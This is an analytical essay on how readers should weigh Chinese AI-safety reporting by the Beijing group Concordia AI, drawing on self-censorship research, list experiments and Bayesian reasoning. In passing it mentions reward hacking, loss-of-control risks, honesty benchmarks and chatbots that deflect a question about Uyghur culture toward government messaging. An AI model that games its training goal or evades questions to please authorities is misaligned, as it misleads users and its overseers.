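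O'Brien (2023), in *Neither Withdrawal nor Resistance*, describes how organizations survive this filter. He started from 121 interviews that his co-author Sarah Lee conducted with Protestant pastors in six cities between 2016 and 2019, then looked for the same behavior in published research on lawyers and NGOs. The organizations that survive stay in close touch with officials and give them credit for successes. They also stay small, cut foreign ties and avoid outspoken activists. Some NGOs have re-registered as for-profit. Some legal and labor groups gradually moved from criticizing the authorities to collaborating with them.

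O'Brien doesn't say how many organizations do this, and the NGOs he studied worked on subjects far more sensitive than AI. A company registration or a cooperative tone doesn't show that a publisher has been through the same process. The study's most useful finding for readers of AI reports is that many of the pastors sincerely believed what officials wanted to hear. They thought small congregations were better, and some saw the government's pressure as part of God's plan.

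Money and career prospects also influence which subjects researchers choose. In an essay in *Scholars Under Siege* (Link, Madsen and Lee), Richard Madsen argues that the government draws academics into work that serves the Party's priorities. For example, a young AI researcher who gets a grant to study model security has not been silenced, but fewer people are left to study AI in policing.

Readers can only notice the selection of subjects by looking across the whole field and finding one that no China-based publisher covers. Messingschlager calls this "missing not at random", a term from statistics meaning that the likelihood of a fact being absent depends on what the fact is. Suppose ten serious AI accidents happen in a year, and the three involving government systems never become public. Someone who carefully studies the other seven will still conclude that government systems are safe.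 Reading more reports from Beijing won't correct the error, because they all lack the same three cases.

### What surveys of scholars add

The best figures on caution among China researchers come from people who work outside mainland China and face much smaller risks than colleagues inside it. Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed 562 of them in 2018, mostly in North America and Europe. About 9% said Chinese authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years. Two thirds thought their research was at least somewhat sensitive, although 57% reported no repressive experience of any kind. Nearly half had described a project differently while in China, and about one in six had abandoned a project.

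Link's argument predicts this gap between fear and experience, though a scholar can reasonably judge a topic to be sensitive without having been punished for it. Only 20% of survey respondents called political pressure from China a very important influence on their research, while 41% said this of pressures within their discipline, such as getting tenure.

In *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, a Harvard-Yenching Institute working paper, Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) adapted the same questionnaire for China scholars in Japan. They received 362 valid responses, a response rate of 63%, compared with 29% for the earlier survey. About 27% of respondents had met obstacles in their research, and 22% had encountered censorship. Scholars in literature and philosophy reported fewer problems than social scientists. AI policy is closer to social science, so the humanities figures give little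 reason to expect fewer problems in that field.

Their most worrying finding is that 43% of the scholars consider political sensitivity when advising graduate students on what to research. If a supervisor talks a student out of a study, it never reaches a censor and nobody can count it.

Leng and Plantan (2025), cited by Ito and colleagues, trace self-censorship among scholars inside China to Party oversight, cautious publishers and signals from colleagues. Jiang's chapter on academic freedom describes a system of student informants at Chinese universities. Most of the key AI safety groups in Concordia AI's count are at universities, so their researchers may also have to be careful in the classroom. Neither work measures how often AI researchers censor themselves, and self-censorship would also affect their answers to a survey that asked them directly.

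### Why Chinese survey answers need care

Researchers get around this problem with list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without asking any of them to reveal it. They randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I exercise every week", and says only how many are true, not which ones. The other group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody can tell whether a particular person in the second group agrees with it, unless that person agrees with all of the statements or none.

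In a study published in 2019, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four such experiments in an online survey in China, each on a standard measure of support for the regime. Support was about 25 percentage points lower in the list experiments than when they asked directly. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick reported a similar result in 2024. Over 90% of their respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in the list experiments.

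List experiments are imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is typically seven or eight points, compared with about three for a direct question put to 1,000 people. Careless answers also distort the result. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 looks like 50% support. If real support were 90% and a fifth of respondents answered at random, the experiment would show 82%, a gap of eight points even if nobody hid their views out of fear. Carelessness on that scale could explain only part of a 25-point gap.

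Reports on AI safety in China often cite opinion polls, and how much self-censorship is likely to distort the answers depends on the question. People have little reason to lie about whether they use a chatbot every day or worry about losing their job to one. "Do you trust the government to manage the risks of AI?" is similar to the questions in the list experiments, so the published figure is probably too high. "Will AI do more good than harm?" falls between these cases, because the government promotes AI and a gloomy answer is a mild form of disagreement.

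The experiments measured support for the regime, and there appears to be no published list experiment on AI in China, so it would be a mistake to subtract 25 points from every Chinese poll on AI. Such polls are least reliable for comparing countries. If 80% of Chinese respondents and 40% of Americans say they trust AI, some of the difference may come from caution in China and some from the sample, since the polling company Ipsos notes that its online respondents in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. A change over time within China is safer evidence, provided the wording and the political climate stayed roughly the same.

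Researchers sometimes leave out sensitive questions altogether. In one academic survey on official policies, the survey firm and a government department for industry and information technology screened the questionnaire. They objected to three questions about trust in the central government, and the researchers removed those questions to start on time.

### Other reasons a report may sound mild

This research covers social media posts, foreign newspapers, pastors, scholars and survey respondents. None of it examined English-language reports on AI policy, so it applies to a group like Concordia AI only by analogy. A bland sentence about a ministry might come from any of the four routes or from a much more ordinary cause.

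Organizations that depend on others' cooperation tend to be polite, in China and elsewhere. When Britain's AI Safety Institute published test results for five leading models in May 2024, it referred to them by colors instead of names, most likely because testers want companies to keep giving them access. CAICT also anonymizes its results for Chinese models, but the British case suggests that this need not be a sign of political fear.

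A group that organizes dialogues between Chinese and American experts also has a diplomatic reason to avoid blaming either side, since neither will return to a meeting if the host has just criticized it. Many policy newsletters summarize documents without judging them. And an author may describe a policy favorably because they think it is good.

*When “State Influence” Becomes a Shortcut*, an essay in the English-language China newsletter Pekingnology, objects to sorting everything Chinese into "state-owned" or "under state influence" and ending the discussion there. The objection is fair, because readers who take criticism of the government as proof of independence and mildness as proof of fear learn nothing from the text beyond what they already believed.

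If house style explains the bland tone, a publisher should be just as bland about OpenAI or the US Congress as it is about the CAC. Fear of the authorities should make it milder about Chinese institutions in particular, though so would a wish to keep clients or a sincere belief in the policy. The clearest test would be to compare someone's writing before and after they left a Beijing publisher and moved abroad, if they had no family or business in China to protect and kept writing about the same subjects. A sharp change in tone, like the one at the newspapers that China blocked in 2019, would be much better evidence than anything now available.

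## Comparing the reports with accounts written outside China

Readers can run a rough test for omissions by comparing Concordia AI's account of an event with one written outside China and looking for facts that appear in only one of them. If the outside writer found a fact in a public document and Concordia AI's account lacks it, secrecy doesn't explain the omission, because Concordia AI could have found the fact too.

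The remaining possible explanations for the differences are the speech rules, problems of access, and scope. Concordia AI focuses on frontier AI safety, so it has a reason unrelated to the speech rules to leave out much of what would interest a human rights group. Authors outside China are also selective, and some are arguing for a position.

### The 2025 standard for generative AI services

In April 2025 China's national standards administration released three standards on the security of generative AI, which took effect that November. The main one lists 31 risks that companies must test their services for. It is formally voluntary but hard to ignore, because companies must submit their keyword lists and test data when they register a service.

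Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* and China Media Project both covered the main standard, although China Media Project dates the standard's release to March. They included very different details.

| Detail | Concordia AI | China Media Project |
|---|---|---|
| 31 risks, with breaches of "core socialist values" at the top | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must comply in practice | Yes | Yes |
| A bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly | No | Yes |
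| Examples of what counts as a political breach | No | Yes |
| Training thresholds, such as 200 examples for each risk | Yes | No |
| Drafters removed a reference to frontier risks | Yes | No |

China Media Project's details make the political purpose much easier to see. Its examples come from separate sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art counts as possible terrorism or extremism. China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs on preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu (now called Z.AI) and DeepSeek named no programs and instead described the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures.

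Concordia AI's account contains the fact most relevant to frontier AI safety. An early technical document behind the standard mentioned deception, self-replication, and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters cut this passage from the draft standard and didn't restore it in the final version. China Media Project doesn't mention the cut, although it would have supported its argument that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety differ.

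Kwan Yee Ng's talk is harder to compare, because Ng gave it in October 2024, six months before the final standard. She covered the technical document and the first draft. She said the document had five main categories of risk but did not read out their names, which were on her slide. She described the focus of regulation so far as "social stability" and data security. "Social stability" is the party-state's phrase, and a listener new to China could easily miss that it includes censorship. Ng openly acknowledged that the passage on long-term risks was missing. She pointed out that a newer framework from the same committee discussed such risks extensively, and left open whether the final standard would include them.

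None of these differences comes from unequal access to information, since the standard is public and anyone can question a chatbot. Most of them come from differences in scope. Scope doesn't fully explain why the question bank is missing, because the same summary includes other testing and training requirements. But the number 2,000 is hardly sensitive, and the editors may simply have preferred other figures.

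The sample questions are more awkward to publish because printing them in English would invite foreign readers to see the tests as censorship, which China-based publishers can't safely criticize. An editor who thought only about frontier risk would have left the questions out, and so would an editor who feared the CAC, so their omission can't show which explanation is right.

### The security minister's essay

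On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk in a magazine affiliated with the CAC. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the essay in some detail. Channing Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank focused on technological competition with China.

According to Lee, Chen began with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic audio and video and automated accounts for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. He recommended stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI development.

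Concordia AI published Brief #28 on 10 September, before the essay appeared. The brief's headline was about China's AI regulator flagging loss of control and biological risks. Brief #29 followed on 23 September, with a headline about China's new AI safety framework and a subtitle that also listed the debate over slowing AI and the talks between China and the United States. Neither the headline nor the subtitle mentions Chen, but a subtitle has room for only a few items, so the omission is not evidence that the editors ignored him.

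The headlines differ in emphasis. Lee built an argument on the minister's essay and mentioned only in passing that the CAC's latest governance framework recognizes loss of control and biological risks. Concordia AI put the regulator's warning and the new framework in its headlines. Both choices are defensible, because the essay is better evidence of what the security ministry worries about and the framework is a better guide to what the standards committees may work on next.

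The law is an unlikely reason to play down Chen's essay, because a minister's published views are among the safest things to quote in Beijing. Scope is a much more likely reason, since Concordia AI's definition of frontier risk does not include political security.

A focus on frontier AI can also lead editors to read too much into official language. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) discussed an essay on national security that repeated a well-known slogan calling for technology to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The editors took this to suggest concern about losing control of AI. That inference is weak because "controllable" in Chinese technology policy often means that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, so an author could use the slogan without having thought about losing control of AI.

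### The rejection of American calls to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that called for slower AI development and described the AI race as one between democratic and authoritarian governments. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) calls his response "a sharp rebuke".

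Lee reports that the ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering" and that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". President Trump also opposed a slowdown. When he met Xi Jinping later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but they did not agree to a slowdown.

Concordia AI covered the subject. The subtitle of Brief #29 includes "Pacing the Frontier", the title of a July open letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to slow automated AI development. Brief #30, on 15 October, led with what would come next for the talks between China and the United States. In May, Concordia AI had also covered the launch of an earlier dialogue, with a headline that described Chinese experts as "cautiously optimistic".

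These headlines emphasize openings for cooperation, whereas the headline on Rao's Semafor article gave the rejection and the warnings equal weight. A group that organizes international dialogues has an interest in showing that they might produce results, which probably explains this emphasis better than fear of the authorities does. Repeating a spokesman's words is safe, and an editor who wanted to please the foreign ministry would have put the rebuke in the headline.

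Concordia AI also reports Chinese hostility toward the United States. Its *AI Safety in China #23* covered an interview with an expert at a national security think tank, described it as "sharply critical of the United States", and listed her complaints about American cognitive warfare and a "tech war" against China. It would be riskier for Concordia AI to write that the foreign ministry's rejection of a slowdown was bad for safety than to report such views.

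### The World AI Conference of July 2026

Accounts of the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai differ more widely. In an Asia Society report he co-authored, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority of their own. Contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and information control. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

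Some of what Graylin heard also served the interests of the people who told him. Several argued that American limits on computing power make labs more likely to cut corners on safety, a claim that helps companies that want more chips.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote for the same publication, sounded more hopeful. He described an emerging network of institutions that evaluate AI safety, and repeated a leading AI safety researcher's quip that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

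*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives only hopeful evidence, so it can't show how common such signals are. The memo comes from MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. It begins with a useful quotation, Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Concordia AI published three posts around the conference. One announced that Xi would attend for the first time, another covered safety updates "from President Xi to cybersecurity", and the third gave takeaways from the group's own forum there. The headlines are about public speeches and events, while Graylin's most useful findings came from private conversations with people he didn't name.

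Fear of losing access may explain the difference best. Concordia AI's staff probably talk to people at Chinese labs far more often than a visitor does, but the group advises some of those labs and needs to keep working with them, so it can't easily publish that its partners see safety as paperwork. Graylin could leave Shanghai and publish what he had heard, although his readers can't check it.

Concordia AI's and Graylin's accounts are much closer on regulators than on labs. Besides Ng's remark about social stability, Concordia AI had reported CAICT's view that Chinese safety tests concentrate on domestic rules and values, so what Graylin wrote about the government would not have surprised a careful reader of Concordia AI.

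Concordia AI can be generous about companies. In August 2026, Z.AI decided to delay releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for safety reasons. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news item on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given such a reason, and that Chinese management of open-weight risks was "becoming more sophisticated". The researcher could also have said, more critically, that no Chinese lab had done this before August 2026. Three months later, Concordia AI and Z.AI published a risk framework together. The public record doesn't show whether they were already working on it in August.

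Some analysts outside China also focus on frontier risk. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese standards roadmap. China Media Project names both men as examples of the optimism it disputes. Foreign analysts therefore disagree about how to interpret Chinese safety policy, and a reader who finds Concordia AI too hopeful may be objecting to an interpretation that some analysts outside China share.

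### What Concordia AI criticizes

Concordia AI often points out weaknesses in official documents and plans. Its newsletters include these examples:

- China's 2025 white paper on national security called for AI oversight, but Concordia AI noted that it "stops short of naming specific AI risk types".
- The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law created no binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI.
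- Guidelines on AI emergencies briefly mentioned AI-driven cyberattacks, but not loss of control or other dangerous misuse.
- Months after China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, its timeline, leadership and structure remained unclear.
- A white paper on arms control warned about AI and chemicals, but Concordia AI observed that its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues didn't mention AI risks.
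- The same issue called it "surprising" that a CAICT report on AI safety didn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had stressed their importance.
- The final rules on AI companions dropped a requirement for a human to take over when a user is at risk of suicide. Concordia AI reported that a softer duty to intervene had replaced it.

This is real criticism, and readers could use it to argue that Chinese policy neglects severe risks. But Concordia AI nearly always criticizes the state for doing too little about AI risk, and none of these examples is a complaint that the state controls too much. Scholars such as Zhou Hui have also criticized the state for doing too little, and officials have tolerated it.

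The editors also sometimes offer a charitable explanation. They suggested that the arms control white paper might have singled out chemicals because China had recently helped host a workshop on AI and chemical safety. That may well be right, and other official documents had mentioned AI risks in the biological and nuclear fields.

At least one comparison with an outside account shows no sign of extra caution. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* appears to cover the same CAICT report that Concordia AI discussed. It notes that all fifteen models in CAICT's hallucination test made things up more than 10% of the time, while Concordia AI concentrated on loss of control and on the weak safeguards of coding models. ChinAI and Concordia AI seem to have had different interests, and Concordia AI's choice was no more favorable to CAICT or to Chinese developers.

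Concordia AI has also politely questioned a policy that Xi personally supports, which a publisher that wanted only to praise Chinese policy would not have done. Xi again promoted open-source AI at the July conference, and on 30 September Concordia AI published an analysis headlined "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?"

### The risk monitor

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the strongest evidence that Concordia AI also reports bad news about Chinese AI. Some of its benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and others measure safeguards or honesty. Concordia AI combines the results into risk indices, so an index can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't weakened.

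In May 2026, Concordia AI announced that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter but that safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This report came just after the launch of version 2.0 of the platform, so part of the increase may reflect changes to the tests or the formula rather than to the models.

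The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, shows how Concordia AI identifies models by name. On one measure of safeguards, where higher scores mean stronger protection, 40% of models scored above 80 and 20% below 60. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. On a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

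The statement about Claude and GPT names the two American top performers but not the developers that did worse. Every Chinese developer in the comparison must have had at least one score of 80 or below, but so must Google, which the platform also tracks. Concordia AI named neither Google nor the Chinese companies, which suggests a polite house style more than fear of offending anyone in China.

A safety group has some incentive to report that risks are rising, because this makes its work look more necessary. It gains much less from reporting that two American companies had the most reliable safeguards, especially when its founder argues that China takes AI safety seriously.

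### Counting the subjects in four newsletters

Because individual examples can mislead, the table counts news items by subject. It covers three issues from the past year, published between about December 2025 and spring 2026, and one from just outside that year, around November 2025. The four issues contain 23 news items with their own headings in the sections on policy and expert views. The count excludes summaries of technical papers and lists of further reading. An item can fall under several subjects.

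| Subject | Three issues from the past year (16 items) | November 2025 issue (7 items) | What the items contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political control of AI content | 1 | 1 | CAICT's remark that Chinese tests focus on domestic laws and values; a guideline on "harmful and illegal information" |
| Surveillance | 1 | 0 | A ban on "large-scale unlawful surveillance" in a draft law by scholars |
| Military use of AI | 1 | 2 | China's arms control policy; a Chinese speech on autonomous weapons; criticism of American cognitive warfare |
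| Failure by a named Chinese company | 0 | 0 | The closest item rates 15 coding models from three named companies, but only as a group |
| Failure by a named ministry | 0 | 0 | The closest items criticize gaps in the work of CAICT, which belongs to a ministry |
| Weakness in Chinese AI policy or a state body's work | 6 | 3 | Gaps in white papers, laws, standards and tests |

The last row shows that the editors are willing to criticize, since nine of the 23 items report a weakness in Chinese policy or in a state body's work. But none of the items blames a named company or ministry for a failure.

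The sample is too small to show how rare these subjects are. If one item in eight described a company's failure, a random set of 23 would contain none about 5% of the time. The four issues are also not a random set, and none dates from the summer or autumn of 2026, when the conference, the slowdown debate and the new export controls dominated the news. Someone else might classify an item or two differently. For example, a report from the World Internet Conference mentioned AI and missiles, which would count as military use under a looser definition.

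The subtitles from that autumn also focus on companies' safety efforts. In Briefs #28 to #31, Concordia AI highlighted Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, ByteDance's new safety department, DeepSeek's work on reward hacking (when a model games its training goal), and limits on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi. The subtitles contain no criticism, though the articles may.

The reports' scope is a poor explanation for why they omit company failures, because whether developers keep their safety promises is a central question for frontier AI safety. Lack of information doesn't explain the omission either, because AI Frontiers pointed out that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of Chinese safety commitments and that no Chinese company had fulfilled the pledges it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. Protecting access to companies is a more plausible reason, but the 23 items don't report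 failures by named American companies either, so house style may be enough to explain the omission.

Concordia AI pointed its readers to this criticism in its newsletter's reading lists. The November 2025 list included the AI Frontiers article, and a spring 2026 list linked to the ChinaTalk article on how little demand there is for deeper safety testing in China. Some of the harshest assessments the newsletter offers appear only in these lists.

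Secrecy better explains why the reports don't describe failures by ministries, since evidence that a ministry didn't enforce a rule is usually in internal files. Published documents are easier to criticize, partly because the critic doesn't need to say who was at fault.

Secrecy explains why the reports lack details about Chinese weapons, but not why they omit public doctrine on military AI. Lee discussed the Chinese military's push for "intelligentization" using a published defense white paper that a Beijing group could also have cited. The reports' scope may explain some of this omission, but the danger of collecting information on the military in China probably explains more.

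Scope explains the gap on censorship less well than it explains the other gaps, because the newsletter doesn't stick strictly to frontier risks. Concordia AI has covered rules on virtual partners for minors and rules for ethics committees, and Brief #31 covered the impact of AI on employment. The political tests that public chatbots must pass are at least as important to Chinese AI regulation as these topics. The editors may consider the tests old news, but the speech rules explain this gap more convincingly than they explain any other in the table.

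The reports contain similarly little about surveillance. Their only mention of it comes from a draft law by scholars at Nanjing University, which would also limit how the state itself uses AI. Concordia AI reported those limits in half a sentence without describing them.

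## How a reader should adjust: which claims to accept, discount or check elsewhere

Concordia AI criticizes gaps in Chinese AI policy but rarely blames a named company or ministry, and it writes little about censorship or surveillance. Readers who agree on that may still disagree about how far to discount the rest of what it publishes. Their decision can affect what they conclude about Chinese companies. According to Maxwell, when Concordia AI staff visited the United States in autumn 2026, American researchers wanted to know how seriously those companies take safety risks.

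Nobody appears to have published a direct assessment of Concordia AI's independence. The closest arguments are about whether China takes AI safety seriously, and most don't mention Concordia.

### The case for a small discount

Most of Concordia AI's policy coverage summarizes public documents. Foreign specialists who read Chinese would soon spot an invented clause, and the group depends on their trust. Its staff also notice things outsiders miss, such as the passage on frontier risks that drafters cut from the 2025 standard on generative AI.

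The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who had relied on Tse's account in 2025, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. He attended the World AI Conference and the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing. In *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he argues against the American claim that China doesn't care about AI safety. His visit was only a partial check on Tse's account, because people who agree to discuss AI safety with a foreign podcaster probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do.

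Outside analysts have biases too. *China x AI Reference List* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out errors in a 2022 survey of Chinese AI research by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET implied that China wanted artificial general intelligence to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, but the policies it quoted seem to be more about market share for Chinese firms. CSET also misdescribed the research at some large laboratories. The list may not be fully independent of Concordia AI, because one of its compilers, Gabriel Wagner, shares a name with a writer of Concordia's newsletter in 2026. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, examines Chinese AI as a threat to American national security. Analysts with that task will look harder for dangers than for safeguards.

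### The case for a large discount

Alex Colville of the China Media Project comes closest to making this case. He warns of an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety. For example, he cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that China cares about "the same safety risks as us". Colville notes that 10 of the 17 companies that signed China's AI safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the 2025 standards, which put political security first. He concludes that the companies probably also understood "safety" in the commitments as putting political security first.

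That doesn't quite follow, since a company can help write rules on political content and also worry about bioweapons. Colville criticizes foreign analysts who read Chinese documents too hopefully, and he doesn't assess Concordia AI. But if analysts in Washington can make this mistake, so can a group in Beijing with an interest in international cooperation.

Two other arguments apply more directly to Beijing publishers. Readers can't tell from a text what it leaves out, and the authorities decide which groups survive to publish. Messingschlager doesn't conclude from such limits that readers should dismiss people with access to China. He complains that critics suspect scholars with access of being co-opted and scholars without it of being ideologically driven.

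It works better to judge each claim in a report by its type than to apply a single discount to the whole report. The arguments for a small discount are mostly about what a report contains, while the arguments for a large one are mostly about what it leaves out. A reader who applies one discount throughout will therefore doubt the report's summaries too much and be too quick to take an omission as a sign that there was nothing to report.

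### Cited documents

Readers can accept most summaries of public documents after a quick look at the original. The first thing to check is the type of document, because laws, voluntary standards, advisory frameworks and scholars' proposals differ greatly in force. For example, in 2025 the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution said that China's national AI safety standards explicitly address catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The main standard on generative AI does not address them explicitly. He may have been thinking of the same committee's framework, which discusses such risks but is only advisory.

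Wording also matters, even in official translations. In July 2024 the Party's leaders published a major policy decision. Its official English version calls on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan to regulate.

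This check can fail if the link is dead, if the document is real but nobody enforces it, or if the reader depends on a chatbot. Fortune (2026) covered a study in Nature on how Chinese state propaganda gets into AI training data. The effects may extend to models built outside China, though the evidence doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any American company's model. A chatbot is probably safer for translating text the reader pastes in than for explaining what a Chinese policy means. It helps to ask the chatbot to leave ambiguous words such as *anquan* in Chinese.

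### Counts and datasets

To check a count, a reader needs the rules for what it includes and ideally the list itself. Concordia AI explained how it selected papers for its spring 2024 report and published the dataset. Anyone can draw 30 papers at random from such a list and decide how many concern frontier AI safety. If a third didn't, Concordia AI's count of 57 papers for April 2026 would fall to 38. But if the same share of the June 2025 papers didn't belong either, that count would fall from 36 to 24, and the growth between the two counts would still be 58%.

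A reader can check a sample of the list for papers that don't belong. To find missing papers, the reader could compare the list with the publication pages of two or three Chinese laboratories, though neither check would detect research that people were too afraid to start.

Definitions can change between editions. In August 2023, China's statistics bureau stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, saying it needed to review its method. When the figure returned the following January, it excluded students and was much lower. Anyone who compared the old and new numbers without reading the definition would have thought the job market had improved dramatically.

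The most important thing to check about a poll is who answered it. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that about 80% of respondents in a survey of Chinese students thought AI would do more good than harm. He may have meant a 2024 poll of more than 1,000 students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities, listed in the *China x AI Reference List*. Students at China's two most selective universities have better prospects in an AI economy than most people, so their optimism is a poor guide to public opinion.

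### Quoted experts

A quotation is usually accurate, but it may not represent the speaker's views or the field's. In a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, the computer scientist Gao Wen, who has lectured the Politburo on AI, and his co-authors warned that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic", according to Sheehan. At the World AI Conference in 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. The two statements are compatible, but each quoted alone would give a very different impression of him. At the same conference, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab urgently called for more safety research.

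The reader should look for the full speech, find out what the expert has said to Chinese audiences, and see who else spoke. Sheehan argues that senior scientists in China often have more influence on policy than their American counterparts, which makes their views worth knowing. But these checks can fail because the expert works under the same limits as the publisher. A speech in Chinese may be just as cautious as the English quotation, and an expert with a blunter view may have turned down the invitation.

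### Claims about what officials intend

Readers should discount claims about what Chinese policymakers think much more than they discount summaries, no matter who makes the claims. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That may be true, but "Chinese policymakers" includes rival agencies with different aims.

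Sheehan shows how to test a claim about what Chinese leaders mean by AI safety in his analysis of the 2024 Party decision. He first noted that the clause on AI safety appeared in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content came up in a separate section. He concluded that *anquan* did not mean censorship in this case. He then read the official commentaries. An explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations but not frontier risks, while an article in the People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan was fairly sure that the leaders had large-scale threats in mind, but unsure which ones.

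Inferring officials' motives from their actions can fail because they may have several reasons for the same act. Sheehan notes that China signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit partly because it feared exclusion from international rule-making. China's backing for CnAISDA probably has a similar motive, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Concordia AI sometimes infers intent from very little evidence. After Xi told Trump in 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, Concordia wrote that this "may indicate" interest in a continued dialogue. The editors hedged the claim properly and reported that the American side hadn't acknowledged discussing AI. The two governments did launch a dialogue in May 2026, but a polite phrase at a summit was weak evidence of that interest at the time.

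Where possible, readers should check whether a ministry has hired staff, spent money or punished anyone, rather than rely on claims about what it intends. In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. CnAISDA appeared the next year, but it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, so even this test was inconclusive.

### Praise, criticism and silence

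Concordia AI wrote that the final version of the 2026 rules on AI companions had removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet, and had "notably strengthened and refined" child protection. A reader can confirm both changes by comparing the draft with the final text. Whether the changes improved the rules depends on how much weight the reader gives to costs for industry, so the comparison can't settle that question.

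When a publisher in Beijing praises a policy, it helps to ask how likely it would be to print the same praise if the policy were bad. Bayes' rule compares that likelihood with the likelihood of the same praise if the policy were good, and the ratio determines how much a reader's belief should change. The numbers below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured how often publishers in Beijing praise weak policies.

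Suppose there are 200 policies, 100 strong and 100 weak, and the publisher praises 90 of the strong ones and 60 of the weak ones. Of the 150 policies it praises, 90 are strong, so praise should raise a reader's confidence that a policy is strong only from 50% to 60%.

Now suppose the publisher criticizes 40 of the weak policies and 5 of the strong ones. (It can praise one part of a policy and criticize another.) Of the 45 it criticizes, 40 are weak, so criticism raises the probability that a policy is weak from 50% to about 89%.

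Missing praise is also informative. In this example, the publisher praises most policies but not 50 of them, and 40 of those 50 are weak. A reader who sees no praise for a policy should therefore be 80% sure that it is weak.

A reader can infer almost nothing from a publisher's silence on a closed subject. If 100 of 200 such subjects involved a real problem, a publisher that reported 5 of those problems and no false ones would be silent on 195 subjects, 95 of which had a problem. Its silence on a subject should therefore lower the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 50% to about 49%.

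The results depend on the assumptions:

| What the reader sees | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise; the claim is that the policy is strong | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| The same, from a publisher that rarely praises weak policies | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| The same, from a publisher that praises nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 51% |
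| Criticism; the claim is that the policy is weak | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| The same, from a publisher that often faults strong policies too | 40% | 25% | 62% |
| Silence on a closed subject; the claim is that a problem exists | 95% | 100% | 49% |
| Silence on a subject where it reports half of all problems | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| Silence on a subject where it reports nine problems in ten | 10% | 100% | 9% |

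Only the ratio of the two chances matters. If the publisher became half as willing to criticize anything, the chances would fall to 20% and 2.5%, but each criticism would still raise the belief to 89%. Criticism from a timid publisher is rarer but just as informative, provided fear doesn't change which policies the publisher chooses to criticize.

How confident a reader should end up also depends on how confident they were at the start. A reader who is 20% sure that a policy is strong should become about 27% sure after reading praise, while one who is 20% sure that it is weak should become 67% sure after reading criticism.

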